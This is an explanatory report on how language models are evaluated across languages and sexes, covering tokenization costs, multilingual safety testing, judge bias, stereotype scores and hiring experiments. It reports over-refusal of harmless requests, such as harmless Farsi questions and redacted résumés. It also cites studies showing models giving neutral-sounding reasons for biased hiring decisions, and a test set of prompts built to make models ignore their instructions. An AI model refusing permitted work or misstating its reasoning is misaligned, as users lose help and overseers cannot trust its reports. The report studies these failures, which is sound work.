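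Training data is the most obvious possible explanation for the gaps between languages. English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, while some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers have few, which leaves models less text to learn from. In *DEPART*, a rise of one standard deviation in resource tier was associated with scores 3.7 points higher on reasoning and 2.2 points higher on understanding, though the interval for understanding included zero. The figures rise to 5.7 and 3.8 if the analysis leaves out how similarly a model represents a language and English. This is what one would expect if more data helps partly by making those representations more similar. But the tiers describe the data that exists for a language, not the data a developer used, which developers rarely disclose.

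A language's script could have its own effect on capability. A model can carry over spellings, names and loanwords between languages that share an alphabet, and tokenizers, which split text into pieces for the model, tend to favour the Latin alphabet. Asturian, a small language of northern Spain, isn't among the languages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Yet models process it relatively efficiently, because it uses Latin letters and resembles better-resourced relatives such as Italian. We can't tell from this example how much is due to the alphabet and how much to the resemblance. A cleaner test would use one language written in two scripts, such as Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin.

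*DEPART* found no clear separate effect of a language's distance from English in grammar, sounds or geography. This is weak evidence that distance doesn't matter, because languages close to English in grammar also tend to share its family and script, and the analysis can't separate their effects.

The strongest predictor was internal similarity to English. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it processes the text. The team gave each model the same sentences in English and in translation, then measured how similar these numbers were halfway through the model. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity was associated with scores 6.5 points higher on understanding and 9.4 points higher on reasoning, and both intervals were well above zero. Since this measure needs only translated sentences rather than an exam, a developer could use it as an early warning that a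 model will do badly in some language.

The team suggests that developers could raise scores by training models to represent other languages more like English. That may work, but the correlation doesn't show it. A model may come to represent Bengali much as it represents English because it has learned Bengali well, in which case forcing the similarity would achieve little. The other possible causes are also hard to establish from correlations. Languages with plenty of text are more likely to use the Latin alphabet, to resemble English and to have had developers' attention, so any one of these factors may correlate with scores only because of the others. The *DEPART* team says that its coefficients are correlational. To establish a cause, someone would have to train models that differ only in, say, the amount of Bengali text, and compare their Bengali scores.

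### Tokenization

Before a language model reads text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list. *The Nordic token tax* (Silfverström, 2026) explains that developers start the list with single letters, join the two pieces that most often appear side by side in a large body of text, add the result to the list, and repeat until the list is full. Common words end up as one piece, while rare words stay in fragments. In GPT-6.1's list of about 200,000 pieces, "meeting" is one token, while the Swedish "mötet" takes two, "mö" and "tet".

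The example also shows that languages are hard to compare word by word. "Mötet" means "the meeting", which takes two words in English. Researchers often measure tokenizers by fertility, the average number of tokens per word, which makes languages that pack more into a word look worse than they are. *DEPART* counts words by the spaces between them, which works poorly for languages written without spaces. The same caution applies to *TokLens* (2026), which found that GPT-2, a model from 2019, produced 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English. Newer tokenizers have brought that ratio below four. Counting tokens for the same sentence in each language avoids the problem.

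Accuracy is often lower in languages whose text takes more tokens. *The Token Tax* could measure fertility for ten of its models, and accuracy was lower in languages with higher fertility in all 50 combinations of model and subject. However, only 12 of the 50 relationships remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and the 50 aren't independent because they come from the same 16 languages. In *DEPART*, the average effect of fertility was negative but not clearly different from zero. The effect also varied widely between models, and on reasoning it typically lay about 6 points above or below the average. *TokLens* found that measures of tokenizer quality predicted scores by language on MMLU-ProX, but notes that these measures partly reflect how much training data each language had. A language that was rare in the developer's text will have both a poor tokenizer and a poorly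 trained model.

Some of the difference in token counts comes from design choices that developers could change. *Explaining and Mitigating* (2025) found that choosing the best vocabulary size for each language significantly reduced the differences, as did allowing tokens to run across the spaces between words. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, propose adding new tokens to an already trained model, which would be far cheaper than training a new one.

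### Equal accuracy at unequal cost

Poor tokenization costs people money even when it doesn't reduce accuracy, because developers usually charge by the token. It also fills more of a model's context window, the limited number of tokens it can consider at once. Silfverström, co-founder of the software company Klang, sent the same 3,000 sentences through twelve recent models from nine developers. Swedish cost more than English on every model, by between 32% and 68%, and Finnish cost up to twice as much. These gaps appeared even though both languages use the Latin alphabet, have plenty of digital text and are spoken in wealthy countries.

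The differences are much larger across the world's languages. *The Tokenizer Tax*, by the research alliance CLEAR, compares token counts in 200 languages. In one model, the language that needed the most tokens used 17 times as many as the one that needed the fewest, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026). Suppose that this model answers 85% of questions correctly in both languages, that a question with its background documents takes 1,000 tokens in the language that needs fewer, and that the developer charges $5 per million tokens. The accuracy and price are invented, but the ratio is CLEAR's.

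| | Cheapest language | Most expensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Tokens per question | 1,000 | 17,000 |
| Cost of 1,000 questions | $5 | $85 |
| Cost per correct answer | 0.6 cents | 10 cents |
| Questions that fit in a window of 200,000 tokens | 200 | 11 |

An evaluation that reported only accuracy would find no gap. The last row may matter as much as the cost. A tutoring program, for example, has to keep a pupil's earlier mistakes in context, and it would run out of context space much sooner in the more expensive language. Responses also take longer when the model processes more tokens.

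Seventeen is the extreme case, but even among the 20 most-used languages online, the language that needed the most tokens took at least 1.5 times as many as the one that needed the fewest. The report on CLEAR's study gives the example of a start-up in Bangalore that may pay more for each request than a competitor in Austin. The difference comes from language rather than location, since a Bangalore company that writes its prompts in English has the same token count as the one in Austin.

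IT之家 quotes an investor in Indian AI companies who wants developers to publish the cost of completing an equally difficult task in each language. Evaluators can already measure this by recording the number of tokens in each question and answer alongside the score. The count should include any hidden reasoning that the developer charges for, because a model that reasons in English before replying in Hindi incurs the extra cost of Hindi only on the question and the reply.

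## Measuring safety by language

Two rates measure how often a chatbot fails a safety test. The harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that it fulfils, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Evaluators need both rates for each language, because it is easy to lower one by raising the other. For example, a model that refuses every request has a harmful-compliance rate of 0% but an over-refusal rate of 100%.

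Suppose an evaluator sends a chatbot 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of two languages, with these invented results:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 90 of 500 (18%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| Harmless requests refused | 10 of 500 (2%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |
| All requests handled correctly | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |

The chatbot needs stronger safeguards in language A and less strict ones in language B, where it might well refuse to tell a nurse the maximum dose of a painkiller. The overall score hides this difference and makes the two languages look equally safe. The score also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless requests. If 900 of the 1,000 were harmful and both rates stayed the same, language A would score 83.6% and language B 96.4%.

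Some answers count towards neither rate. A model that misunderstands a harmful request may reply with nonsense, which helps nobody but doesn't show that the model would have refused if it had understood. Counting nonsense as safe can make a model look safer in a language simply because it is worse at that language. It is better to report these answers separately.

### What recent tests found

*SomaliBench Eval* (2026) recounts that researchers found in 2023 that safeguards were weaker in low-resource languages. Yet some large safety audits still use only English, including *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), which tested 21 open-weight models.

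AI safety institutes and other government offices have begun to test models jointly in several languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts per language, including 400 from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, and 251 designed to make a model ignore its instructions. In some languages, the test used only part of this set. Native speakers checked the translations, and human graders decided whether each answer was acceptable.

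One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average, and the other 73.7%. Other languages tended to lag slightly behind English, but all were within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. The choice of model therefore mattered about as much as the choice of language. Of the types of harm tested, manipulated instructions had the weakest safeguards, with only about half of answers acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Swahili for at least one model. But English did worse than other languages on privacy, trailing the best of them by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

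These acceptability rates do not measure how often models complied with harmful requests, because some prompts were harmless and an answer also had to be relevant to be acceptable. Over-refusal shows up mainly in the graders' comments. For instance, one model often refused harmless questions about intellectual property in Farsi and was more cautious there than in English.

The models didn't always answer in the language of the question. When prompted in Cantonese, one model replied entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time. Its Cantonese result still reflects what a Cantonese speaker would get, but it is weak evidence of how safely the model writes Cantonese.

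*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later tested two models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of just answering questions. Each model received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, all involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Pass rates ranged from about 33% to 57% for one model and 14% to 35% for the other. English was slightly ahead overall, but the lead came from one model, and no language was consistently safer across risks. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 54%, so many of the differences between languages could be noise.

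Models passed in this exercise by refusing malicious tasks and handling harmless ones properly. Refusing a harmless task counted as a failure, and being unable to complete one could also count. An agent with a 40% pass rate might therefore be dangerous, overcautious or just bad at using the tools. Execution failures were common, occurring in about 30% of harmless tasks in English.

Developers publish some multilingual results too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, and gives both rates for all seven languages together. (The harmful-compliance rates below are 100% minus the published share of harmless responses.)

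| Claude Fable 5.1 | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt | 5.33% | 0% |
| With the Claude.ai system prompt | 0.47% | 0.34% |

The system prompt made the model much less likely to help with harmful requests and slightly more likely to refuse harmless ones. But the pooled figures don't show the rates for individual languages. If each language had the same number of prompts, a rate of 5.33% could mean about 5% in every language, or 37% in one and zero in the other six. The extreme case is unlikely, since *Section 8*, a summary of the card for the earlier model Claude Mythos Preview, describes only minimal differences between the same seven languages. However, none of the seven has as little digital text as Somali. Anthropic also ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the results apply to the model rather than the whole service.

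*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) is more informative on over-refusal because it gives a separate rate for each language. It compares two open-weight models, Apertus and Llama, before and after multilingual safety training. It also marks 16 languages that the training left out, so readers can check whether any improvement extends to them.

### Safeguards can make answers less helpful

A model may also answer a harmless question but leave out useful information because the topic sounds dangerous. An over-refusal rate misses this loss. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured it by comparing four models with versions of the same models that had their refusal behaviour removed. They used 1,800 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, 300 each in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which of the two answers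 was more helpful. The safety cost in a language $L$ is the share of prompts where it preferred the version without safeguards, and the extra cost relative to English is

$$\text{extra cost}_L = \text{cost}_L - \text{cost}_{\text{English}}.$$

Comparing the same model with and without safeguards separates the usefulness lost to safeguards from the model's general weakness in a language such as Thai. In most languages, safeguards reduced usefulness more than in English, and protection against harmful requests was weaker. In Chinese, protection was nearly the same as in English, but most models lost more usefulness. On two of the three sets of prompts, both versions refused almost equally often, so refusals could explain little of the loss there. The answers with safeguards were mainly less practical and less complete.

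A model can have a low cost because its safeguards rarely activate. This happened with Qwen3-32B in some languages and left users more exposed to harmful answers.

More multilingual training data may make models safer across languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, trained models to refuse harmful requests using a dataset in 12 European languages. Training only in English did not make the models reliably safe in the other languages, even for the same kinds of harm. Training in several languages could improve safety without lowering scores on Global-MMLU, a test of general ability.

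### How the grader can create or hide a gap

Human graders are expensive, so many evaluations use a language model as a judge. If the judge is better in some languages than others, its mistakes will affect the gap. Let $p$ be the true harmful-compliance rate, $m$ the share of harmful answers that the judge misses, and $f$ the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{measured rate} = p(1-m) + (1-p)f.$$

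Suppose a judge never flags a safe answer but misses more harmful ones in Telugu than in English:

| | English | Telugu |
|---|---|---|
| True harmful-compliance rate | 10% | 15% |
| Harmful answers the judge misses | 10% | 40% |
| Measured harmful-compliance rate | 9% | 9% |

The judge has missed a five-point gap. If the true rate were 10% in both languages, the same judge would measure 9% in English and 6% in Telugu, and the model would look safer in Telugu.

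Errors this large are plausible. In the joint test of chatbots, Vij and colleagues found that the judge's grades differed from those of human graders on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Mandarin answers, but on no more than 5% of English ones. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge accepted a harmful answer because it opened with a warning. The judge was also sometimes too strict. It accepted an English story about a man named Caleb who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but rejected a Farsi version in which the man had an Afghan name.

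Judges did worse at evaluating agents. Seah and colleagues used two judges. One disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter than people in Mandarin.

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested whether automated graders favour some languages. They had eight graders score the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional human translations. Four graders were language models that gave marks from 1 to 5, and four were reward models, which developers train to score answers and often use to train other models. The language models' average marks were about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher for the most favoured languages than for the least favoured. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic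 tended to get high scores from both kinds of grader, while English, French and Italian tended to get low ones. For reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its score was −0.81, so languages with less text online usually scored higher.

This is surprising, since models are generally worse at those languages. Zhou and colleagues suspected that graders give higher scores when they are less certain what a good answer looks like. Scores were higher when graders were less certain, but the language still made a difference after the researchers accounted for this.

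Developers usually check a grader by showing it two answers in the same language and counting how often it scores the better one higher. This check won't reveal the problem, because a grader that adds a point to every Hindi answer will still rank the Hindi answers correctly. Most of the graders in the study were right over 90% of the time, but when Zhou and colleagues applied a single pass mark to all languages, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points. In one case, the worse answer to "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" accepted the question's premise. A reward model scored this answer −4.51 in English, where it failed, and 3.57 in Ukrainian, where it passed.

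The same problem could affect moderation classifiers, which score messages for risk and block those above a cut-off. Zhou and colleagues tested judges and reward models instead, so the gaps in classifiers may be larger or smaller. A company that uses one cut-off for every language can test its classifier on the same harmful and harmless messages in good human translations. It can then compare, across languages, the share of harmful messages the classifier lets through and the share of harmless ones it blocks.

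Yoon and colleagues partly avoid the problem, because their measure of helpfulness compares two answers in the same language. Their measure of protection is more vulnerable. It is the drop in unsafe answers, as judged by GPT-4.1, after safeguards are added to a model. If GPT-4.1 misses 40% of the unsafe answers in Thai both with and without safeguards, the measured drop will be 40% too small, and Thai speakers will appear less protected than they are.

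### What native speakers can check

Native speakers can estimate a judge's errors by grading a sample of the same answers. Rearranging the earlier equation then gives a corrected rate:

$$p = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{1 - m - f}.$$

For Telugu in the example, the corrected rate is $0.09/0.6$, or 15%. The sample must include answers that the judge accepted, because the harmful answers it missed are among them. The sample also has to be fairly large. If 20 answers in it are harmful and the judge missed 8 of them, the 95% confidence interval for $m$ runs from about 22% to 61%, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 23%.

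Raw agreement between judge and human can also be misleading. If a model refuses 95% of requests, a judge that labels every answer a refusal will be right 95% of the time but miss every harmful answer. *SomaliBench Eval*, which compares refusals in English and Somali, therefore has a native-speaking author check some of its judge's labels and reports Cohen's kappa as well as raw agreement. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, and would be zero for the judge that labels every answer a refusal.

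Native speakers also notice things that a literal translation of the grading rules would miss. Vij and colleagues found that models often avoided blunt refusals in Farsi, French, Japanese and Korean, where they can seem rude. In Farsi, the judge overlooked refusals unless they came at the start of the answer. A prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test copyright infringement, but the poem's copyright had expired in Canada, where the Cantonese grader was grading. When a user argued against educating girls, the English answer firmly condemned the idea, while the Farsi answer disagreed only mildly. Both counted as acceptable, so the scores did not reflect the difference.

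Human graders also make errors. Only one person graded the Farsi answers, and graders sometimes gave a different grade when they saw an item again. Having at least two native speakers grade some of the same answers would show how much of the disagreement with a judge reflects disagreement between people.

### Why a lower bias score may not mean less bias

Tests of stereotyping have a similar problem, because a model that doesn't understand the question can look fair. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) tested ten open-weight models in eight languages. Each of the 362 English items has a context and two continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. For example, a nurse finishes a night shift, and either "she" or "he" is exhausted from caring for patients. Most items came from BBQ or StereoSet, an established test of stereotypes. Google Translate translated them all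 into the other seven languages.

The score measures which continuation the model finds more likely. If $\ell^+$ is the average log-probability per token of the stereotyped continuation and $\ell^-$ that of the other, the stereotype score is

$$SS = \frac{e^{\ell^+}}{e^{\ell^+}+e^{\ell^-}}.$$

A score of 0.5 means no preference, and a higher one means a preference for the stereotype. The average score was below the English level in all 70 combinations of model and language. After correction for multiple testing, 28 of the 70 drops were statistically reliable:

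| Language | Average stereotype score | Items where the stereotype wins | Models with a reliable drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.536 | 63% | – |
| Spanish | 0.528 | 57% | 0 of 10 |
| French | 0.519 | 57% | 1 of 10 |
| Chinese | 0.517 | 54% | 3 of 10 |
| Arabic | 0.516 | 56% | 5 of 10 |
| Korean | 0.510 | 54% | 5 of 10 |
| Hindi | 0.506 | 54% | 8 of 10 |
| Swahili | 0.505 | 51% | 6 of 10 |

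Counting only which continuation wins gives 39 reliable drops. The 70 results aren't independent, because all ten models read the same translations. Kumar also reworded the English items to measure how much scores change when the language stays the same. The typical shift was 0.008, and none of the 30 comparisons showed a reliable change. Averaged over the models, scores fell clearly further than rewording could explain in Hindi, Korean and Swahili, but not in Spanish.

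A model that understood no Hindi would have no reason to prefer either continuation and would score about 0.5, so the Hindi results don't show that the models are less biased in that language. Translation can also weaken the test. Swahili uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so the two sentences about the nurse can become identical. Kumar removed 37 translations with this kind of problem, but subtler errors remained, such as the name "Ebony" being translated as the wood.

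Neither explanation seems to account for the whole drop. If the models had failed to understand, their scores on individual items should have moved towards 0.5, but in most languages they stayed about as far from it as in English. Hindi scores were closer to 0.5, which Kumar attributes to longer sentences. An AI judge rated 69% of the translations as fully faithful, and on those alone the drop beyond the effect of rewording was still 0.018, compared with 0.020 for all items. But no native speaker reviewed the translations, so the judge may have missed some problems.

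The biggest change was in which items showed a preference for the stereotype. A model's score on an English item correlated at 0.48 with its score on a reworded version, but at only 0.23 with its score on a translation. The models may have different associations in different languages, or the translated sentences may no longer express the same stereotype. Kumar's data can't separate these possibilities. Either way, the lower average shows that the models favour American-style stereotypes less in Hindi, but not how they treat stereotypes that matter in India, such as those about caste. Testing those requires items written for the purpose by people who know the stereotypes.

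## Measuring performance by sex

Researchers use "gender bias" for several different problems. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review, reports that 93.7% of the 16 studies that looked for gender bias found it. But some of those studies concerned how well a model performed a task, while others concerned letters of recommendation that made men sound assertive and women sound warm. It helps to separate three questions, because each needs its own test:

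| Question | Whose sex matters | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system work equally well for women and men? | The user's | Compare scores on the same or similar requests from women and men |
| Does it treat women and men alike when it assesses them? | The person it assesses | Swap the name or pronouns in a record and compare the results |
| Does it portray the sexes accurately? | The people in its output | Count who appears in which role and compare the counts with a reference, such as employment statistics |

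A system can pass one test for sex bias and fail another. For example, a recruitment company's software might transcribe dictation equally well for female and male recruiters, but rate women's résumés lower than men's or write job adverts that refer to every engineer as "he".

### Does it work equally well for women and men?

Testers of speech recognition can't easily change only the sex of a voice, so they usually have to compare different people, ideally saying the same words in similar conditions. Women don't always fare worse. When Koenecke and colleagues tested speech services, black men had the highest word error rate, so a company that checked only women's voices would have missed them. But the recordings were interviews, so part of the difference between the sexes may come from what people said or how they said it.

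A tester can give a chatbot the same request and change only the user's name. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a 2024 OpenAI paper by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, compared ChatGPT's answers to users with typically male and typically female names, using another language model to look for differences. The quality of the answers was about the same for both groups, and fewer than 1% of the differences reflected a harmful stereotype.

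Later work suggests that a result like this is only partly reassuring. Weeber and colleagues found that models react far less to a name than to a stated identity. Women and men could still get answers of different quality because they ask about different things or write differently. Evaluators therefore need to pair a name swap with a test that scores answers to real requests from women and men, topic by topic.

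Both tests should measure whether the answers are correct and useful, not just whether they differ. A chatbot that suggests a salad to Emily and a steak to James may be stereotyping them, but both recipes might work well.

### Does it treat women and men alike?

Care services in the US and UK use language models to summarise case notes. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether a summary depends on the sex of the person it describes. Rickman took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London and used Meta's Llama 3 to make a second version of each with the person's sex swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" or the reverse. Rickman excluded notes that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, because changing the sex would have changed the situation. Four models then summarised both versions at six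 lengths, producing 14,808 pairs of summaries.

Both versions of a note contained the same health terms, so any difference in the summaries came from the model:

| Model | Physical health terms, women | Physical health terms, men | Mental health terms, women | Mental health terms, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (Google, 2024) | 14,391 | 15,065 | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | 13,696 | 13,618 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
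| BART (Meta, 2019) | 6,735 | 6,734 | 1,608 | 1,704 |
| T5 (Google, 2019) | 5,568 | 5,640 | 1,426 | 1,379 |

Only Gemma's differences were statistically significant. Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men. It described men as having "complex" problems 167 times, compared with 105 times for women. In one pair of summaries, the man went to hospital with "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "health complications". Rickman checked whether the models were inventing illnesses for men and found only 18 invented medical terms across all four models, so Gemma was mostly leaving details out of the women's summaries.

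Two automated measures of sentiment rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than its summaries of men. Councils allocate care by need, so a summary that makes a woman sound healthier could lead to her getting less help, even though an evaluator might read the ratings as bias against men. Rickman did not measure care decisions, so we don't know how often women would get less help for this reason.

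The two sentiment measures were unreliable. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.09, and they gave opposite results for which sex BART described more positively. Rickman dropped a third measure because it gave different scores to the male and female versions of the original notes. Other evaluators could easily make the same check by running the grader on the swapped inputs before any model summarises them.

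Llama 3 showed no significant differences on any measure. It had also tidied and rewritten the notes, so this result would be more convincing if it held for notes prepared another way. Still, two models released in the same year behaved very differently on the same records, so a council can't learn much about one from testing the other.

### From a swapped name to a signed gap

Résumé screening has attracted many more experiments. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran one of the largest, with 48,048 pairs of male and female candidates for each of 13 models. One pair works like this:

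1. Take a real advert for an entry-level job at a large US company.
2. Invent a candidate with a particular education and work history, and make two copies of the profile.
3. Put a typical man's name on one copy and a typical woman's name on the other.
4. Tell the model that it is a hiring manager, show it one copy at a time, and ask for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.
5. Score the pair +1 if only the man gets a yes, −1 if only the woman does, and 0 if both get the same answer.

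The gap is the average of these scores. If only the man succeeds in $b$ pairs and only the woman in $c$ pairs, out of $n$ pairs altogether, then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n}.$$

For GPT-3.5, released in 2023, only the man succeeded in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827:

$$\frac{1{,}750-827}{48{,}048} \approx 0.0192.$$

The model favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.71 to 2.13. A positive gap favours men here because the formula subtracts women's successes from men's. Some studies subtract the other way, so evaluators should always state which sex a positive gap favours.

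The table shows six of the 13 models. The last column is the share of pairs in which the two candidates got different answers, $(b+c)/n$.

| Model | Only the man succeeds | Only the woman succeeds | Gap (positive favours men) | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,750 | 827 | +1.92 | 5.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,137 | 3,926 | −5.80 | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 597 | 1,484 | −1.85 | 4.3% |
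| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1,991 | 3,008 | −2.12 | 10.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 1,873 | 1,886 | −0.03 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1,738 | 1,684 | +0.11 | 7.1% |

The gaps for Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini are indistinguishable from zero. Changing the name still changed the outcome in more than 7% of pairs, but the changes in each direction almost cancelled out. Perhaps the models favour men for some jobs and women for others, or react to particular names whatever the sex. A tester could find out by breaking the gap down by job and by swapping one man's name for another. If swapping men's names changes just as many answers, sex has little to do with the changes.

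Another useful comparison is with a résumé that has no name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that adding a name, whether male or female, lowered one version of Gemini's rating of an underqualified candidate and raised one version of Claude's rating of a well-qualified candidate. Comparing only men with women can miss effects like these because both scores move together.

### Why some experiments favour men and others women

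GPT-3.5 was the only one of the 13 models to favour men significantly. Ten of the other twelve, all from 2024 or later, favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of newer models reversed its direction. This is plausible, but they had only one model from 2023, and release date can't fully explain the difference. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three versions of LLaMA 2, on 120 real résumés. Averaged over the models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé.

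Results also depend on what the model is asked. When Gerszberg and colleagues asked what salary to offer, most of the same models suggested less for women. The largest gap was in consulting, where the model Mistral suggested 89 cents for a woman for every dollar for a man, though its gap across all industries was under 3 cents. The models had favoured women in hiring, so an evaluator who asked only about hiring or only about pay would have seen bias in only one direction.

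Software that ranks résumés without a chatbot may behave differently. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models that turn a résumé and a job description into lists of numbers and rank candidates by how closely the lists match. Using more than 500 résumés, they found that the models favoured men's names. But in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), they report that discrimination was especially marked against black men.

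Race also complicates the results that favour women. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT score about 361,000 résumés and found higher scores for women. But their later summary for VoxDev, *AI in hiring*, reports that leading models put black men at a disadvantage. A single figure for the gap between men and women would average the treatment of black men with that of white men.

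Chatbots of the same generation can favor different sexes. In *FAIRE* (2025), models ranked résumés with men's and women's names, with 1 as the best rank. GPT-4o gave women an average rank of 1.15 and men 1.50, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave men 1.11 and women 1.89. When GPT-4o scored résumés instead of ranking them, men did slightly worse in human resources but better in business development. Wang and Wu (2024) also found in *JobFair* that bias varied by industry. Seven of the ten models they tested were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, and the bias was strongest in healthcare.

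The wording of the job advert can shift the result. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six small models rate how well candidates suited 40 invented adverts. Adverts with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered women's scores, and adverts with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive" partly reversed this. The effect was moderate, at 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means the two sets of scores don't overlap. In the main comparison, though, the job titles changed along with the wording. A "Senior Sales Strategist" advert used the assertive words and a "Patient Care Coordinator" advert the cooperative ones, so some of the effect may come from the job rather than the wording.

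Tests with simple prompts can also miss a gap. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found very little bias when short prompts told models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet not to discriminate. When the prompts included details that a real employer might add, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, differences in interview rates by race or sex rose to as much as 12 percentage points, always favouring women over men and black candidates over white ones.

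A strict cut-off may explain part of this. If a model accepts almost every qualified candidate, a slight preference for women rarely changes a decision, but it changes more when many good candidates are close to the cut-off. A screening system is therefore best tested with the employer's actual prompt, adverts and acceptance rate. Reading the model's reasoning is no substitute, because Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions.

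Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested whether the preference for women extends to Japan. They converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format, wrote the prompts in Japanese, and gave each résumé 12 men's and 12 women's names. On a ten-point scale, women scored 0.16 points higher on average, with a confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.20. To compare models, the team divided the average difference within pairs by the standard deviation of those differences:

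| Model | Standardised preference for women | After an instruction to ignore gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.13 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was close to GPT-4o, at 0.34 without the instruction. Telling the models to ignore gender didn't eliminate the preference, and Llama's grew slightly. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of it, but GPT-4o then refused 42% of requests because the redacted text triggered its content filter. Removing names also leaves other clues, such as a women's college or a sports team. Karvonen and Marks instead altered the model's internal representation of race and sex, which kept the gaps below 2.5 points in all their tests. This requires access to the model's internals, which most employers don't have.

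### Does it portray the sexes accurately?

Testing how a model portrays women and men requires a baseline. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* had models invent patient records for 20 diseases and compared the share of women in them with real figures. Llama 2 and two of the Qwen models got the share significantly wrong for 18 of the 20 diseases, all except preeclampsia and prostate cancer, which each affect only one sex. Two smaller models seemed less biased, but mainly because they produced so many invalid records.

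For many jobs and countries, reliable figures don't exist. For *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), Kazemi, Popli and colleagues therefore surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the US about who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. They asked eight models the same questions and got broadly similar answers. Then, without mentioning gender, they asked the models to write scripts and other media about a person in each role, and recorded the main character's sex.

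The percentages below are rescaled scores. An answer that men do something "most often" counts as 75% male, and a script with no clear main character counts as 50%.

| Language and nationality in the prompt | Male share when asked directly | Male share in generated media |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Indian | 50.5% | 84.4% |
| Yoruba, Nigerian | 39.1% | 71.9% |
| Swahili, Kenyan | 46.6% | 62.4% |
| Hausa, Nigerian | 40.8% | 50.3% |
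| English, Indian | 46.6% | 51.3% |
| English, Kenyan | 44.9% | 51.3% |
| English, Nigerian | 43.0% | 51.3% |
| English, American | 41.1% | 51.3% |

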